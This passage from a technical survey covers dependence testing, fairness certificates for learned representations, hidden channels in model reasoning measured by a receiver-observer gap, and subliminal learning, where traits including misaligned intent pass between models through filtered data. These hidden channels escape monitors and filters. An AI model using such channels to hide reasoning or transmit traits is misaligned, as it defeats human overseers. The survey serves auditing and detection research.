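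This limit is worse than the one on ordinary independence tests. The coin-toss construction showed that every ordinary test misses some dependences, but a permutation test still detects many others and keeps its false-alarm rate. Here, shuffling Z is valid only among people with the same Y, and when Y is continuous, no two people share exactly the same value.

An informal argument shows why conditional independence is hard to test. Suppose R and Z are dependent at every income level, and we then alter digits far beyond the decimal point in each person's income so that they encode Z. The exact income now determines Z, so R and Z are conditionally independent given income, but the data look unchanged to anyone who doesn't know the code. A test that must avoid falsely reporting dependence under every possible code therefore cannot report dependence in the original data either.

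The problem disappears if Y takes only a few values. Shah and Peters point out that an auditor can then run an ordinary independence test at each value of Y and combine the results. For a binary outcome, the auditor shuffles Z separately among people with Y = 1 and among people with Y = 0, and reports dependence if either p-value is at most 0.025, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate below 5%.

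Measuring dependence within each outcome leaves smaller samples. He and colleagues shuffled the training labels within each outcome to find the conditional AUROC that chance alone could produce. This threshold was 0.523 for CelebA and 0.578 for the X-rays, where one combination of diagnosis and tube was rare. Weak leakage among patients with that combination could easily stay below the threshold.

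Dividing a continuous outcome into ranges is only a partial remedy. If one group earns more even within an income range, a representation that records only income will still depend on the group within that range, and the test will wrongly reject independence given income. Shah and Peters propose predicting both the representation and the group from Y by regression, then testing whether the prediction errors covary. This test is valid if the regressions are accurate enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. But it detects only covariance between the errors, so zero covariance does not establish conditional independence.

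A stronger dependence measure makes this procedure invalid. Let R = Y·N₁ and Z = Y·N₂, where Y, N₁ and N₂ are independent standard normal variables. R and Z are independent given Y. The best prediction of each from Y is zero, so the errors are R and Z. These do not covary, but both tend to be large in magnitude when Y is far from zero. HSIC applied to the errors would detect this dependence, so an auditor would wrongly report a violation of equalised odds.

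### What each penalty guarantees about a later classifier

Methods for learning fair representations penalize dependence between R and Z in the training loss. The penalties differ in what they imply about a classifier trained later.

| Measure, in the population | If it is zero | If it is small but positive |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | every linear score has the same average in both groups | no limit on disparity |
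| HSIC, characteristic kernel | zero disparity for every classifier | no limit on disparity |
| Mutual information | zero disparity for every classifier | a limit on every classifier's disparity |

The parity example illustrates the first two rows. Its covariance is zero, but the linear threshold rule gives a disparity of 50 percentage points, and a classifier that computes R₁R₂ gives a disparity of 100. Shrinking both coordinates brings fixed-bandwidth HSIC close to zero but does not change the disparity a classifier can reach.

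For mutual information, the limit follows from Fano's inequality. If the groups have equal size, a classifier with disparity Δ guesses group membership correctly with probability (1 + Δ)/2, so a limit on accuracy is also a limit on disparity. Gupta and colleagues prove a version for groups of any size. They show that I(R; Z) is at least as large as a function of Δ and the group share, and that this function strictly increases with Δ. The table compares the two limits for equal groups.

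| Mutual information (bits) | Largest disparity by Fano's inequality | Largest disparity by Gupta and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.7 points | 7.4 points |
| 0.01 | 11.8 points | 23.5 points |
| 0.1 | 37 points | 74 points |

The formula is about twice as loose because its proof bounds Δ by the integral of the absolute difference between the two groups' densities, when half that integral is enough. Even the tighter limit is weak for small groups. If one person in a thousand belongs to the protected group, a classifier can have a disparity of 90 percentage points while R contains less than 0.01 bits about membership.

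A developer also needs an upper bound on the mutual information, which samples alone cannot provide. Gupta and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the representation and use the identity

I(R; Z) = I(R; X) − I(R; X | Z),

where X is the original input. The known noise gives an upper bound on the first term, and a contrastive estimator like InfoNCE gives a lower bound on the second. The difference is an upper bound on I(R; Z), apart from sampling error. In their experiments, however, they doubled the weight of the second term because this worked better. The training loss then no longer bounds the mutual information, so a low loss does not certify a low disparity.

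*Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) defines approximate parity as a small value of I(R; Z). It constructs randomised representations that keep as much information about the task as possible while limiting both I(R; Z) and the representation's total information.

An adversarial penalty gives no comparable guarantee because, as Gupta and colleagues note, it controls disparity only against the adversary used in training.

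### Fairness certificates

A certificate is a high-confidence upper bound on the disparity of any later classifier. The coin-toss construction rules out such a bound for an arbitrary continuous representation. Certified methods therefore restrict the representation or assume something about the classifier.

*Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) restricts the representation. It bounds the error of an empirical estimate of the largest disparity by

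2 · Σ_z √(I_χ² / n_z),

where n_z is the number of examples in group z and I_χ² is the χ² mutual information between the input and R within that group. This measure is infinite if R is a continuous, deterministic function of the input, but it can be finite if the developer adds noise. It is also finite if R takes only k different values, since it is then at most k − 1. In that case, the auditor can simply compare how often each value occurs in the two groups. With 50 values and 5,000 people per group, the estimate of the largest disparity is off by at most 10 points on average.

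Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, let the user choose both the limit ε and the confidence level. Their method, FRG, has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts, and train a representation on the first.
2. On the same part, train an adversary to predict Z from the representation.
3. On the second part, compute an upper confidence bound on the adversary's disparity.
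4. Release the representation if the bound is at most ε, and otherwise report that no solution was found.

A classifier's disparity equals |Cov(Ŷ, Z)| divided by the variance of Z, so training the adversary is another search for a function that covaries with the concept. The third step applies the equivalence test described earlier to one fixed probe. The guarantee for *every* classifier depends on the assumption that the adversary is the best possible one, which Luo and colleagues only approximate by ordinary training. This assumption can fail, as in the cases where a neural probe scored at chance but a support vector machine recovered the concept.

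On three datasets, the six other methods compared either exceeded the chosen limit with probability of at least 10% or predicted the outcomes less accurately than FRG. Luo and colleagues also considered bounds from information theory, which would not require an optimal adversary, but found them too loose to certify useful representations. They say an earlier method, FARE, gives practical certificates that hold with high probability but does not let users set the limit and the confidence together.

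### Fairness gaps measured after HSIC-based erasure

Akbari and colleagues measured two gaps between groups in the decisions of task classifiers, before and after applying Obliviator, their HSIC-based eraser. The parity gap is the average difference between the groups in how often the classifier predicts each class. The within-outcome gap is the root mean square, over classes, of the difference between the groups in how often the classifier correctly identifies members of the class. In the two sentiment rows, erasure stopped when probes predicted race with 55% accuracy.

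| Data | Parity gap before | Parity gap after | Within-outcome gap before | Within-outcome gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, BERT | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.157 | 0.046 |
| Biographies, DeepSeek | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.152 | 0.066 |
| Tweets, mentions | 0.219 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.042 |
| Tweets, sentiment unrelated to race | 0.108 | 0.024 | 0.136 | 0.091 |
| Tweets, sentiment strongly related to race | 0.375 | 0.067 | 0.382 | 0.092 |

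Both gaps shrank in every row, although independence is only supposed to remove the first. When sentiment was unrelated to race, a useful classifier could have satisfied both criteria, yet the within-outcome gap fell by only a third. In the last row, part of the improvement came from the large loss of sentiment accuracy, because a classifier that gave everyone the same answer would have no gap of either kind.

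The parity gap for biographies looks small mainly because it is averaged over 28 professions. If each profession has equal weight, the differences with BERT still add up to 0.41 after erasure. With gender groups of equal size, someone who saw only the predicted profession could guess gender correctly about 60% of the time. This conflicts with the near-chance probe accuracy that Akbari and colleagues report for the finished edit, unless the gaps come from an earlier stage of erasure or the average is weighted differently.

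Simai and colleagues report that their conditional autoencoder balances accuracy and parity better than Obliviator. On sentiment classification with BERT, at a parity gap of about 0.03, it kept roughly 69% accuracy, compared with 67% for Obliviator with task labels and 60% without them. They also warn that erasure does not guarantee fairness.

All of these gaps are for one classifier trained for an ordinary task, and another classifier on the same representation can have a much larger gap. In the data on mentions, the two racial groups are the same size, and a nearest-neighbour probe found about 7 points of leakage in the autoencoder's codes. If a lender's or employer's decisions followed that probe, the disparity between the groups would be about 15 points.

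## Hidden channels: when a message is present but the observer cannot read it

Let M be a message and T something an observer can see, such as a text or a network's activations. A *hidden channel* is a dependence between M and T that the intended receiver can use and the observer cannot. By contrast, a developer who erases gender from a representation wants nobody to be able to recover it. The receiver in a hidden channel may have better predictors than the observer, or extra information such as a secret key. Nobody has to intend the message, because the receiver can be the next layer of a network.

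### A feature that linear probes miss

A 2026 interpretability puzzle contains a hidden channel of this unintended kind. Its small network turns a short text into a vector and predicts whether the text has each of eight properties, such as mentioning food, with accuracy above 95% on all eight. At a hidden layer with 64 units, linear probes recovered seven properties with an AUROC of at least 0.995. For the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, the linear probe scored 0.487 and a small neural probe scored 0.987.

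The network stores whether a text mentions a country along roughly the same direction as whether it mentions food. Vectors for texts that mention food lie on one side of a boundary. Vectors for texts that mention a country lie close to that boundary, on either side, and the rest lie further away. Texts with and without a country therefore differ in spread but hardly in mean, so a linear probe doesn't detect the country property. The squared distance from the boundary alone predicts it with an AUROC of 0.976. Food and countries occurred independently in the test texts, so a correlation between them can't explain the result.

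A quadratic probe on the eight directions of greatest variance scored 0.973, so an auditor didn't need to know the direction in advance. The observer in this case lacked only a richer probe, but some channels cannot be read by any probe that has access to T alone.

### Relative entropy between ordinary and message-carrying text

The classical theory of hidden messages imagines two prisoners who exchange letters while a warden reads them all. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a choice between two hypotheses. Either a letter comes from the distribution of ordinary text, P_C, or it comes from the distribution of text with a hidden message, P_S. The measure of hiding is the relative entropy

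D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(t) · log₂(P_C(t) / P_S(t)),

where the sum covers all possible texts t. A scheme is ε-secure if this value is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

The relative entropy between texts with and without hidden messages also measures dependence, but here the concept is whether a text hides a message, not what the message says. It is zero exactly when the text is independent of that concept. Processing the text cannot increase it, so it limits how well any detector can perform. Suppose it is 0.01 bits per letter and a detector wrongly flags 5% of innocent letters. The detector can then catch at most 8% of letters with hidden messages. If it examines 100 independent letters together, their relative entropies add up to 1 bit, and the limit rises to 60% at the same false alarm rate.

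The definition assumes that everyone knows both distributions, including what ordinary text looks like. Cachin warns that its value depends on how accurately the model describes real data. An encrypted message can have exactly the same distribution as random bits, so it would be perfectly secure if the prisoners normally sent each other random bits, but no warden would allow them to. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn replace relative entropy with a definition based on observers with limited computing power.

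Nobody has a reliable sample of the ordinary reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Anwar and colleagues point out that collecting one is circular, because an auditor would first have to know which reasoning hides something. Ordinary reasoning also differs between models, so a sample from one model may not suit another.

### A shared key

The parity example becomes a hidden channel if the observer sees only one of its two informative coordinates. The text T and the receiver's key K are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The message M is 1 if T and K agree and 0 otherwise.

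Without the key, the message is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the text, so the mutual information I(T; M) is zero. Given the key, the text determines the message, and I(T; M | K) is one bit.

Suppose an auditor has unlimited pairs of texts and messages, and a perfect independence test. The auditor will correctly find that T and M are independent, whichever dependence measure the test uses. If ordinary text also takes its two values equally often, Cachin's relative entropy is zero too. But the auditor would be wrong to conclude that nobody can learn anything about the message from the text.

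More data would not fix this failure, as it could for a test with too few examples. The failure does require a new key for every pair. If one key applies to the whole sample, T and M either always agree or always disagree. A permutation test with HSIC then detects the dependence at p = 0.03 from eight pairs, four with each message. An auditor therefore has to check what stays fixed across the sample as well as the sample's size.

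### The receiver-observer gap

A receiver who uses a message behaves differently because of it, and an auditor may be able to measure that difference. Anwar and colleagues do so with *generalised usable information*. Ordinary usable information measures the improvement in a probability forecast. The generalised version allows any score, such as accuracy on a task. If X is the task description, the gain from T for a class of predictors is

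gain = (best expected score with X and T) − (best expected score with X alone).

The *receiver-observer gap* is the receiver's gain minus the gain of an observer of similar ability who does not know the encoding. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap, which is 1 if the observer gains nothing and 0 if both gain equally. In the shared-key example, the text raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 100% and leaves the observer's at 50%. The gap is 50 percentage points and the normalised gap is 1, although the independence test found no dependence.

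Anwar and colleagues first checked that the measure responds to the strength of an encoding. They showed the receiver a model's plain reasoning and the observer the same reasoning with some words encrypted by a simple letter-substitution cipher. With the same model in both roles, the normalised gap rose steadily from 0 with no words encrypted to 1 with all of them encrypted. A smaller observer had a negative gap when few words were encrypted, because it benefited more from the reasoning than the larger receiver did.

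They then trained models to use code words while tracking a coin through a series of flips. One model used two code words, and another used those two plus two more.

| Receiver | Observer | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four code words | No code words | 0.92 |
| Two code words | No code words | 0.70 |
| Four code words | Two of the four | 0.29 |
| Same model as the observer | Same model as the receiver | about 0 |

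The observers in the second and third rows each lacked two code words, but the gaps were very different. An auditor therefore has to measure how much the observer understands rather than infer it from the size of the codebook.

A further test used summaries of loan applications, with six private encodings of the information needed for the decision. The trained receivers were always right, while an observer trained on ordinary summaries was right 48% to 74% of the time, leaving gaps of 27 to 52 points. A poorly prepared observer can make a channel look more secret than it is, and part of the largest gap came from the observer's unfamiliarity with the style of the summaries. When the observer first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which would reduce the gap from 52 points to about 35.

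The gap can be zero even when the text openly reveals the information, so it does not measure dependence. In another loan experiment, the applicant's nationality determined the decision, and a model learned to write summaries whose tone differed by nationality. An untrained copy of the model could also use the tone. Both predicted the decision with 88% accuracy, and the gap was not positive.

When the task was to name the nationality, the summary helped neither model, so the gap was again zero. But nationality determined the decision in these data, so anyone who could predict the decision could have named the nationality equally well. The second gap was zero because both models failed to use information they had.

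The size of the gap generally depends on the task. On the same partly enciphered texts, the gap was near zero for solving the problem, because the cipher left numerals unchanged, but large for detecting inserted remarks about being evaluated. The auditor must also be able to show the same text to both parties, test their responses safely, and wait long enough for the message to affect them. A gap near zero therefore supports a claim only about the task, observer and time period tested.

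### Subliminal learning

In *subliminal learning*, a trait passes from one language model to another through data that appear unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues published the original experiments in *Nature* in 2026. The usual design has five steps:

1. Researchers instruct a *teacher* model to love an animal, for example owls.
2. The teacher continues thousands of number sequences.
3. A filter removes responses that are malformed or that refer to the animal.
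4. A *student*, which starts from the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining sequences.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal. They compare its answers with those of a control student trained on sequences from an uninstructed model.

The student names the teacher's animal more often than the control does. Here the trait is the message, the sequences are the text, and the student is the receiver. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misaligned behaviour, and used computer code and written reasoning instead of numbers.

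van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect with 10,000 sequences per student. In the most extreme case, they used politicians instead of animals. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers and the student of the Trump-favouring teacher in about 78%. The effect varied widely. Some students became less likely to name their teacher's animal, and one of the three models tested, Ministral 8B, showed almost no transfer.

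### Tests of the data

van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a logistic probe to tell a trait-carrying teacher's sequences from control sequences. Its AUROC was 0.53, and they conclude that the two sets are not meaningfully separable. This score concerns single sequences, however, while a student learns from thousands. If the small excess over 0.5 is real and the sequences are independent, adding up the probe's scores over 1,000 sequences would raise the AUROC to about 0.99.

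*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) shows how much this kind of addition can improve detection. A *base model*, which is a language model before developers train it as an assistant, computes the log-probability of a response after a description of an assistant that loves owls, and again after a description of one that loves trains. The difference between the two is the evidence from that response, and the method adds this evidence over many responses. For number sequences, AUROC rose from 0.62 with one sequence to 0.96 with 30.

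The ordinary classifiers used for comparison were language models that took the two candidate instructions and a response as input and predicted which instruction had produced the response. The table gives AUROC with 30 responses.

| Instructions to tell apart | Base-model probabilities | Generating model as classifier | GPT-4.1 as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls or trains (numbers) | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
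| Owls or eagles (numbers) | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Secret wish to harm the user, or no instruction (text) | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The answers in the last row were ordinary advice, filtered to remove anything noticeably harmful. Asking a model whether its own output hides something is therefore a weak test, even when its base version assigns clearly different probabilities to the output.

A classifier can also score low when dependence is strong. The two classifiers were tested on number sequences from the owl-loving model and an uninstructed one, and their AUROCs were 0.02 and 0.21, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Reversing the first classifier's judgements would give an AUROC of 0.98, but an auditor without labelled examples would have no reason to reverse them.

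The base model scored only 0.52 at distinguishing number sequences produced by models with a secret wish to harm from those produced by models with a secret wish for friendship. The method also requires the auditor to supply the candidate traits.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, removed that requirement. They start from a proof that the data identify the teacher's instruction. For a candidate instruction s, the expected loss of the original model on the teacher's data is a constant plus the average relative entropy between the teacher's outputs and the outputs under s. That relative entropy is zero for the true instruction and, under the conditions that make language models injective, positive for every other one. With unlimited data and computing power, an auditor could therefore recover the instruction by finding the one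 with the lowest loss.

The difficulty is finding the instruction. Hu and colleagues ran each method 20 times on sequences from teachers that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Seven existing methods never produced an instruction that named the animal, an eighth did in seven runs, and their own method, SALVE, did in 18. SALVE trains a set of vectors to take the place of the instruction, then prompts the model to put those vectors into words. It builds the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions with the lowest loss.

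SALVE also identified the trait in datasets from which the student had learned nothing, so a student's normal behaviour does not show that its training data lack a hidden trait.

### Tests of the student

Questioning the student can miss a trait it acquired. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students with Qwen's default system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation. One student of a teacher that favored wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers with the same prompt, but in only 13% without it. The rate before training was 9%. An auditor who left out the prompt would have found only a small part of the effect.

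Nief and colleagues consider this transfer of traits fragile. Most experiments use LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights fixed and learns small additions to them. The *rank* of these additions limits their complexity. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when all the weights were trainable. This is good evidence against assuming that every student inherits its teacher's traits, but weaker evidence about whether the data contain those traits, since SALVE recovered traits that students had failed to learn.

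A test for the teacher's exact trait may also be too narrow. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how training changed the probability of 30 possible answers, such as colours. In 75.3% of 900 cases, another answer gained more probability than the one the teacher preferred. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than "emerald".

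The percentage is less surprising than it sounds, because if training changed the 30 answers at random, any given answer would not gain the most about 97% of the time. Better evidence is that answers related to the teacher's trait gained more on average than unrelated ones in all 30 experimental conditions.

### Searching the weights

Some auditors look for the trait in the change that training made to the student's weights. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, do this without knowing the trait. The same teacher generates several datasets for different tasks, and each one trains a separate copy of the base model. Let Δ̄ be the average weight change and S the covariance matrix of the changes across datasets. The estimated trait direction is proportional to

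S⁻¹Δ̄,

which has the same form as the least-squares probe Σ⁻¹c. Multiplying by S⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions that vary between tasks, such as skills, and favours those that every dataset changes in the same way.

The method recovered animal preferences from experiments with seven new tasks. The supporting theorem defines a direction's inconsistency as the variance of its component across datasets divided by the squared mean. If the trait's inconsistency is at most a tenth of any skill's, only about 1% of the estimate's squared length points away from the trait, apart from small error terms. The theorem assumes that the trait's strength does not vary with the skills a task requires. Egan and colleagues stress that the method returns a direction whether or not a trait exists, so the auditor has to amplify the direction and observe how the model's behaviour changes.

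No single audit covers every case. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, tested a score based on the direction of the student's first weight update, which an auditor can compute before training the student. In a toy network, the score predicted transfer almost perfectly (AUROC 0.997). It was unreliable for preferences that language models transmit through similarities between words in the output layer, although a scan of word probabilities after training could detect these. Students also acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect for a tendency to agree with the user, and four audits missed the transfer. Madl found no validated way to screen for naturally occurring channels before training.

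*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, November 2026) showed that a trait learned from numbers can also affect how a model represents images. The students were copies of a model that processes both text and images. After training on number sequences alone, 53 of 56 represented unrelated images as more similar to images of the teacher's trait. The measure is a shift in the mean representation relative to the original model, so a simple linear comparison was enough to detect this once the auditor had both models.

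When students supplied the text representations for an image generator, a student with a cat trait raised the share of cat pictures by 8.9 percentage points on one prompt. Students with colour or art-style traits changed the pictures by less than one point on average, although their representations had shifted. An audit of the pictures alone would have missed many of these traits, but Amjith and colleagues could identify nearly every student's trait by listing the words that the student's weight changes made more probable.

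Identifying the topic does not reveal the teacher's attitude to it. Students of teachers instructed to hate cats also produced more cat pictures. In 39% of their text answers, they named a cat as an animal they love, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model.
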